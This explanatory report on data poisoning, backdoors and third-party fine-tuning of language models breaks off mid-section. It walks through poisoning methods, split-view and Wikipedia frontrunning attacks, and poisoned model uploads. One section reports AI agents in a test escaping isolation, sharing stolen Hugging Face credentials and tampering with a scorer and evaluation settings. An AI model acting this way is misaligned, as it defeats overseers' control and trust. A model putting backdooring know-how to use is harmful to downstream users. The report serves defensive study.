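# Data poisoning and third-party fine-tuning of AI models: who can plant a backdoor, and whether data provenance and other defences stop it

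## What are data poisoning, backdoors and third-party fine-tuning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data an AI model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger in the input, which can be a particular word, phrase, style or situation. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning data, or in other ways if they control the training process or the finished model. Third-party fine-tuning is further training of an existing model by somebody other than its developer. It is an ordinary practice, not an attack, but it lets more people change what a model does.

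Suppose a backdoored model answers English questions in English, but answers in Spanish whenever a question contains the words "silver teapot". The phrase is the trigger, and the change of language is the hidden behaviour. This backdoor is harmless, but one built the same way could make the model do something dangerous, such as comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses.

Poisoning is older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Image recognition was a later target. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in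 which researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, so that the classifier misread signs with a sticker. The review found 65 relevant papers on language models alone.

### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to calculate how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. Developers adjust these weights by training the model in stages, with different data at each stage.

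In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and its weights shift to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that a base model asked for the capital of France may produce more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its data. The text comes largely from the open web. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read.

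Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as training on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, weighted towards mathematics, science and code.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and good answers. People or stronger models write the answers. Training raises the probability of each answer given its instruction, so the model learns to imitate the examples. The datasets can be tiny compared with the pretraining text. Verma needed only a few hundred worked examples to get a search agent, a model that sends queries to a search engine, to produce queries good enough to grade.

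A developer may then tune the model to people's preferences. In the usual method, described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), workers compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the main model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic engages such workers through outside data platforms.

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own output. It makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a reward model or an ordinary program. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, used programs that checked mathematics against known answers and ran code against test cases, giving credit only to code that passed all of them. The outside inputs at this stage are therefore the tasks and the grader, and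 a fault in the grader becomes a fault in the model. In one of Verma's runs the training score held steady at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. That was an accident, but someone who controlled the grader could do it on purpose. They would be limited by the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does some of the time. For example, rewarding answers in Spanish has no effect on a model that never answers in Spanish.

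### The poisoning formula

Researchers usually write the attack down for supervised fine-tuning, because the data there comes in pairs. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, give the standard form. The clean dataset joins each prompt $x_i$ to the response $y_i$ that the developer wants:

$$D_{\text{clean}} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N_c}$$

The attacker chooses a trigger $t$ and a function $g$ that applies it to a prompt, then joins each altered prompt to a response $y_j^*$ of the attacker's own choosing:

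$$D_{\text{poison}} = \{(g(x_j, t),\, y_j^*)\}_{j=1}^{N_p}$$

Training then runs on the union of the two, $D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Minimising the sum means finding the weights that make the listed responses, both clean and poisoned, as probable as possible. This is the normal objective of supervised fine-tuning. The attacker only adds examples to the dataset, and an honest developer then trains the model on them.

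In the teapot example, the clean pairs are ordinary questions with English answers, and the poisoned pairs are questions containing "silver teapot" with Spanish answers. A model that always answered in the same language would fit one of the two sets badly. A backdoor forms because fitting both sets requires weights that make the model's answer language depend on the phrase.

*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, splits the same sum into a clean part and a backdoor part, with a factor $\lambda$ that sets the balance between them. An attacker who runs the training can set $\lambda$ directly, while one who only slips examples into someone else's dataset has to influence the balance through those examples.

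The function $g$ can do more than insert a phrase. Iwahana and colleagues also used a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure as triggers. The behaviour doesn't have to be a fixed reply either. A model with a secret loyalty, for example, has been trained to advance one actor's interests without disclosing it.

Pretraining data has no prompts and answers, so an attacker poisons it with documents in which their chosen text follows the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a model similar to the teapot model by resuming the pretraining of an existing model with poisoned text. The resulting model switched from English to German whenever it met the trigger. Some poisoning involves no trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which politically slanted answers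 in a fine-tuning set shifted the model's leaning well beyond the topics in those examples.

### Measuring a backdoor, and missing one

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. For $n$ test prompts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} F\big(f(g(x_j, t))\big)$$

where $f$ is the trained model and $F$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Fendley and colleagues also allow values in between, for behaviour that comes in degrees, such as insulting language.) If 200 questions containing "silver teapot" bring 188 answers in Spanish, the attack success rate is 94%.

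The result depends heavily on how the experimenters define $F$. Iwahana and colleagues, who studied backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, counted a success whenever a keyword search found no refusal in the reply, so a muddled reply counted as much as a harmful one. They used 99 test prompts, so each prompt changes the success rate by about one percentage point.

The rate also means little by itself, since a model that always answered in Spanish would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more measures, which an attacker also wants close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which the language does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger, such as "silver kettle".

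Ordinary tests fail to detect a backdoor in a model with high clean accuracy, because the model answers benchmark questions much as a clean model would. Running more of the same questions barely helps. If one ordinary prompt in ten million contained the trigger, a tester who tried 10,000 prompts would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of encountering it, and the attacker can always pick a rarer phrase.

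Triggers may not need to be as exact as this suggests. When Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026, it reported that fragments of the true trigger often activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. But Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoors generally did not activate on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Both results can hold, because Microsoft tested pieces of the real trigger and Souly and colleagues tested lookalikes. A tester's chance of activating a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger probably varies from one backdoor to the next.

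### Third-party fine-tuning and deployment

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task or subject by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In third-party fine-tuning, someone other than the model's developer does this, such as a law firm that wants the model to follow the firm's drafting style or a hobbyist who retrains a free model for storytelling.

Outsiders have different levels of access to a model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and accept training examples through an API, an interface for other people's software, so the customer supplies data but never receives the weights. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download them, retrain them and post the result, sometimes as an adapter, a small set of added weights that people can share separately. A company can also download a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned instead of doing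 the training itself.

OpenAI is closing the API route. On May 7, 2026, it announced that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. According to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, active customers can start new jobs until then, and models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

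A third party that fine-tunes a model can poison the dataset deliberately or unknowingly train on examples that somebody else poisoned.

Vassilev and colleagues count a model as deployed once it is in live use, whether inside a company's own application or through an API, so internal use counts. Under this definition, a model that has finished training, or whose weights have been posted on a download site, is not deployed until somebody uses it. Poisoning happens before deployment and causes harm afterwards, often when the model is used by people who had no part in training it.

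### Prompt injection, malware and model swaps

Three other attacks can produce similar symptoms, and the remedies differ.

Prompt injection works through text that the model reads while it runs. A web page might contain the sentence "answer in Spanish from now on", and a model that summarises the page might obey it. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The injected text doesn't change the model's weights, so the model goes back to English once the text is no longer in its input, whereas a poisoned model carries the behaviour in its weights into every conversation. The two attacks can overlap, because a web page could be input for this year's model and training data for next year's. An attacker could also use an injected page to deliver the trigger for a backdoor planted long before.

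Malware in a model file is a conventional software attack. A model comes as weights together with code that runs them, and Microsoft notes that an attacker can hide a program in the file or its metadata that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The program could steal passwords from the computer without changing the model's answers. Malware scanners look for such code, but they cannot detect the teapot backdoor, which consists only of numbers that training has adjusted.

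A model swap replaces an approved model, or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), with an altered version, and requires no data poisoning. For example, a company might test a model thoroughly, but an intruder or dishonest employee could then replace it with one that answers in Spanish when a trigger appears. Comparing the running files and instructions with the approved ones would reveal the swap. It would not reveal a poisoned model, because the approved version would already contain the backdoor.

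### The parts of a threat model

Whether an attack is realistic, or a defence any good, depends on what each side can do. A threat model writes those assumptions down.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals for attacks on generative models: making the system unavailable, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information, and enabling uses that the owner has blocked. Souly and colleagues' attacker must also keep the attack secret by leaving the model's normal behaviour and abilities unchanged.

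Attackers also differ widely in their access. An attacker may control some of the training data, the weights, or outside material that the model will read in use, or may only be able to send the model queries. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which an outsider can reach by placing content on the web, from later stages, which require access to some part of the developer's pipeline.

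Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, as well as in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about it, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use. This assumption makes experiments easier to run, but it may also make attacks look more effective than they would be in practice.

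The budget is how much the attacker can change. Fendley and colleagues express it as the poison rate, the number of poisoned training examples divided by the total. Souly and colleagues use an absolute count, having found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried.

Iwahana and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defender. A defender who trains the model can see the training data and controls the procedure, but the attacker has access to some or all of that data. A defender who downloads a finished model has only the weights, and the attacker controlled both the data and the training. A customer who uses a model through an API is worse off than either and cannot, for example, use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files.

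Iwahana and colleagues also assume, in both of their settings, that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker planted but not the trigger. With the teapot model, the defender would already know to look for a change of language. People who download a stranger's model seldom know this much, so a defence that works under this assumption may protect them less well.

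## Who can tamper with a model, and at which point in its supply chain?

A language model's supply chain starts with the people who write web pages and ends with the company that deploys the model. It also includes dataset hosts, contractors who write worked examples, staff who run the training and, increasingly, AI systems that write or grade the training material. Any of them could alter what a model learns. They differ in how much they can change and in how well they can predict what the developer will do afterwards.

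*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists states, criminals, business rivals, insiders and people with few resources among the plausible attackers. The table groups attackers by what they can write to, because very different attackers can have the same access. For example, a state agency that edits Wikipedia has the same access as a teenager who does.

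| Attacker | What they can write to, and when | How much they can change | What they know of the pipeline | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who publish or edit web pages | Text and images, before a crawler or snapshot collects them | A tiny share of the data, but possibly thousands of documents | Public crawl schedules, not the developer's filters | Users of any model trained on that crawl |
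| Owners of dataset hosts and lapsed domains | Files behind a published list of links, until the developer downloads them | Usually under 1% of a dataset for a domain buyer; all of it for a host that stores the files | The exact list of links, not how the developer will train | Developers who download after the change, and their users |
| Labelling contractors and data vendors | Worked examples, ratings and graded tasks, before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | A few examples for one worker; whole datasets for a vendor | The task instructions; workers may not know the client | The client's users, and those of rival developers with the same vendor |
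| Publishers of open weights | Weights, accompanying code and templates, before anyone downloads them | Everything in the release | Their own training in full, but not what the downloader does next | Downloaders and their customers |
| Company staff | Data, graders, weights and system prompts, at any stage | As much as their permissions and colleagues' reviews allow | More than anyone else | All users of the company's models, including its own staff |
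| State-backed intruders | Whatever the accounts they steal can reach | As much as those accounts permit | Little at first, more as they read internal files | The same people as for the stolen account |
| AI systems that write training data or grade answers | Synthetic examples and scores, sometimes training code as well | Potentially a large share of a later training stage | Whatever files and instructions they can read | Users of the next model |

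Customers who fine-tune someone else's model and people who publish adapters for it can also alter it, but only after the original developer has released it or opened it to fine-tuning.

### Web pages and lapsed domains

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker's examples are already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could get them there. They found that developers did not always download the same data that the curator had indexed.

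LAION-400M, for instance, was a dataset that contained only the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images. Each developer downloaded the images from the original sites. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anybody can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning. The buyer could not change the captions, which were part of the published dataset, but did not need to know when the next download would happen, because every later download would fetch the new picture.

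At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01% of some newer datasets to 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 face dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

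The team then checked whether anybody still downloaded these lists. They bought several lapsed domains from each dataset and set up a server that returned an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they logged the requests and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a separate test with the same number of images, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

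Poisoning Wikipedia required a different method, because its volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site but offers developers a complete copy. At the time of the study, it began making a new copy on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site five minutes later. An attacker can therefore make a malicious edit just before the copy, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning.

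They could predict that moment because Wikipedia's software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. For article $i$,

$$\hat{t}_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, which Wikipedia publishes, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times in the previous one. If the software reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

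An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot captures it, but late enough that volunteers have little time to undo the change. The team estimated that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. The team calculated these figures from the public record of past edits and made no edits of its own. It conceded that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But an attacker with a narrow aim would need far less than that, and could try the same article again at the next snapshot.

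The study showed that attackers could use these routes, but found no sign that anyone had. It searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. LAION-400M had none, and the other dataset had one, whose new owner was a domain speculator serving advertisements.

These figures are now out of date. Six datasets have since added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a changed file, and the most popular download tool can check them. However, three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no such protection. For Wikipedia, the team recommended copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot to give editors time to catch vandalism. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share they catch from 50% to 90%.

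Developers have also changed where they get their data. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the leading laboratories had scraped most of the web many training runs ago, and that much of the recent improvement in models comes from specialist data they pay for. Web text still makes up the bulk of pretraining data, and Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the ability to poison a small amount of web text is more valuable than it seemed in 2023. But an attacker who wants to influence the later stages of training now has to target sources other than the web.

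### Propaganda and protest

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is the clearest case of people publishing web pages with AI in mind. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. Hershkovitz adds that the network has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia.

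The publishing campaign is well documented, but its effect on training is not. A chatbot with a search tool can cite a page it has just retrieved, even if the page was never in its training data. Citations therefore show that chatbots retrieve the network's pages when answering questions. To show poisoning, researchers would have to find the network's claims in answers from a model with search turned off, and then rule out other sources for those claims.

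Some protesters also want to corrupt training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who discuss filling the web with misleading text, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to make barely noticeable changes to their pictures that disrupt training. It also says that companies filter their data heavily, so a misleading page may never reach a large commercial model. Specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be easier to affect because they often use narrower datasets and fewer checks.

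Lists of real attacks often mix such campaigns with experiments. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of poisoning, but two of them are experiments. These are the work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which nobody changed a public page or picture, and a 2018 study on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The other two are the Pravda network and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly redirected through conversation in 2016.

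### Contractors and data vendors

Data vendors sell training material that isn't available on the web. Mercor, a San Francisco company valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as radiology and corporate law to produce it for AI laboratories. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. This material is used in a later stage of training that involves much less data than the web-text stage, so each example has more effect on the model.

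Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, describe a dishonest supplier who contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data but can't change the model's design or training settings, or control what users type once the model is running. A backdoor activates only when someone supplies its trigger, so Liu and colleagues used an emotional tone, such as anger, as the trigger. Ordinary users would then activate the backdoor without knowing it existed.

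A single contractor has much less opportunity to tamper with a model than the vendor does, because one person writes only a fraction of a dataset and may not know which model it is for. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* cites reporting that Mercor did not tell its workers whose AI they were training. A contractor with a grudge against one laboratory could therefore poison another's model by mistake.

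In March 2026 Mercor became the best-known example of a breached vendor. The company confirmed that it was among thousands of victims of malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of data. It posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors working with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not confirm the authenticity or scale of the leak. According to Biometric Update, *Fortune* reported that the intruders may have reached clients' datasets. *Wired* reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to Futurism.

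All of this concerns theft, which does not itself poison a dataset, but the breach could help someone poison one. An intruder who can read a dataset before delivery may also be able to change it, depending on the stolen account's permissions. Outsiders could learn from stolen files what a laboratory's tasks and grading rules look like, which attackers on the open web don't know.

One vendor can also connect companies that otherwise keep their pipelines separate. Mercor already supplies several competing American companies. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November 2026 that Mercor also wants Chinese AI developers as clients.

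### Publishers of open weights

Someone who publishes a model controls everything in the release, so they don't need to sneak anything past a developer and only have to persuade people to download it. Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, where anyone can post models and datasets. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety training removed. Those models are openly altered, whereas a malicious publisher would present an altered model as an ordinary one.

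Attackers have done this repeatedly, but with malware. The Next Web (2026) traces the problem to at least 2024, when two security firms found models with "hidden backdoors" on the site. "Backdoor" here usually means software that gives an intruder control of the user's computer, not a trained response to a trigger. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes one such case, which the security firm ReversingLabs named nullifAI.

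The largest case by download count came to light in May 2026. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) described a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal details from text. The fake reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word but included a program that stole data from Windows computers. It became Hugging Face's top trending model and recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers probably inflated that number to make the fake look trustworthy, so the number of real victims is unknown.

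A wider search in November suggests that such uploads are rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of them came closer to tampering with the model itself. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report on the same scan, explains that the attackers left the weights alone but altered the chat template, the text that wraps each user's message before the model reads it. A hidden instruction in the template made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user ran that command, it extracted a malicious program from the model file and started it. In the other three repositories, the attackers used hidden instructions to try to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a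 script.

Changing the template resembles a model swap more than data poisoning. The scan's low count doesn't rule out trained backdoors, because the researcher's tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions and, like other malware scanners, would miss them. Malware is easier to find than a trained backdoor and benefits the attacker sooner, so confirmed cases would consist mostly of malware even if some people were also publishing backdoored weights.

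### Company staff and intruders

Employees have access that outside attackers lack. Someone on a training team may be able to add examples after the filters have run, change how heavily examples are weighted, or alter a grader. They also know which tests the model will face. However, they rarely work alone. An employee can fairly easily backdoor an experimental copy, but it harms nobody until the company chooses it for release or internal use, and other teams normally have a say in that choice. Poisoning a shared dataset or grader avoids this problem because colleagues then build the backdoor into the official model themselves, but it also leaves evidence that they can find.

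An intruder who steals an account gains its permissions. States can be patient, and Hershkovitz warns that one might plant a backdoor years before a crisis in which it would be useful. However, none of the confirmed incidents of 2025 and 2026 described here involves a state-backed intruder or an employee altering a laboratory's training data.

### AI systems inside the pipeline

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, now do much of the work that once required an employee's access. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research division was using the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour agent shifts per researcher workday. The agents' most common job was writing research and infrastructure code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in later OpenAI figures, agents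 succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Other models write synthetic training data or grade answers. If one of them had a backdoor or a secret loyalty, it could pass bad examples or skewed scores to its successor without any person intending it.

OpenAI's technical report on a mid-2026 incident describes AI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be isolated. From June 26 until early July, they had administrator control of Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that research jobs drew on. After OpenAI closed that route, agents used another weakness in the store to reach the internet. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and shared the credentials with other agents. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging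 Face. Access to the package store or to Hugging Face would be useful to an attacker who wanted to poison other people's models.

The episode closest to the training pipeline came on July 19. By OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Outsiders have not checked this account. Redwood Research, which took part in an independent review with the evaluation group METR, says the review covered almost exclusively July 7 to 13 and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside its scope.

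This is evidence of access but not of poisoning, because changing an evaluation setting alters a measurement and leaves the weights unchanged. The agents in the earlier attack also seem to have had a narrower aim than poisoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they worked together to fool or tamper with the test's automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But if a developer used such a scorer in reinforcement learning, training would reinforce any successful attempt to fool it. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack had trained during a period when agents were exchanging notes through the package store. Text written by some agents may therefore have influenced the training of others, although nobody planned it.

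Agents can also write to the public web. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was supposed to give them read-only access to the web, but they used the wiki to share answers. Any crawler that later collects those pages will pick up text that no person chose to publish.

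AI agents are also starting to upload malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that posted a fake Llama model containing a password-stealing program. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the security firm JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

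### How realistic is the access that researchers assume?

In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) review poisoning experiments on every stage from pretraining to the databases that finished models retrieve from. They object that most of these experiments assume, without justification, that the attacker can insert or alter some of the data. Large developers are stricter in practice. Meta filters the web text for its Llama models for safety and quality, and developers generally supervise the production of their instruction and preference data. Companies that fine-tune a model usually collect a small dataset themselves and can check it. Even when poison gets in, later training may dilute it, and an attacker who reached only an early stage has no control over later ones.

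The objection is strongest against experiments in which an outsider edits a developer's private instruction data. It is weaker for web text, and He and colleagues themselves cite the work on Wikipedia snapshots as the kind of practical evidence they want. A filter that looks for unsafe or badly written pages may also pass a poisoned page that is neither. The Mercor breach, a year after their paper, showed that intruders can get into a company that produces supervised data.

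*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, run between April and July 2023, of 271 people who work with AI in ordinary companies. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. An attacker who plants a backdoor also needs to send the trigger to the finished model, and only 4.7% reported that outsiders could reach both the training data and the model.

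Grosse and colleagues also compared their survey responses with the share of training data that researchers let an attacker alter. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents drew that proportion of their data from public sources, and most drew either less or much more. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, but that all six attacks they examined remain possible in practice.

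Other answers in the survey suggest that attackers have indirect routes. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from there. An attacker could poison such data at its origin without access to the company's copy. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, a route covered in only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers. By this measure, researchers have overestimated how easily outsiders can edit a company's dataset and paid too little attention to the models that companies download.

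The survey is a limited guide to the largest language models. Its respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through social media and online communities, and about a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. They reported on AI systems of all kinds, at a time when far fewer companies were building on language models. No comparable figures exist for the leading laboratories, partly because large developers typically keep their training datasets private, as He and colleagues note. This secrecy makes attacks harder, but it also keeps outsiders from learning how much of the data comes from vendors, public collections or other models.

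## How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

An attacker seems to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples to plant a simple backdoor, regardless of how much clean data is in the training set. That number was about 250 documents in the largest controlled pretraining experiments, and it has been as low as a few dozen examples in fine-tuning. More complicated behaviours have required more poisoned examples, and for some attacks the proportion of poisoned data also matters.

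According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of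 poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

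$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token $w_t$ after the ones before it. Predictable text scores low and gibberish scores very high. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

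The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for all four sizes. Its last column shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the data.

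| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The attack on the largest model worked with 250 documents. It would have taken about 5,400 if it had required the same share of the training data that worked on the smallest model, 0.0035%. If the pattern continues, larger training sets will give attackers more places to put their documents without requiring them to write more.

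This may be partly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

The team checked the result with its English-to-German backdoor, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the team packed more of them into each batch, the group of examples processed before each update to the model's weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison to learn the backdoor. An attacker whose documents land at random in a huge dataset would rarely have two in the same batch, so this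 effect would seldom increase the number needed.

### Dozens of examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. Wan and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples could make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. But experiments at the time did not vary the amount of clean data, so they could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset.

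Souly and colleagues did vary it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a curve to the results, in which $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole dataset:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

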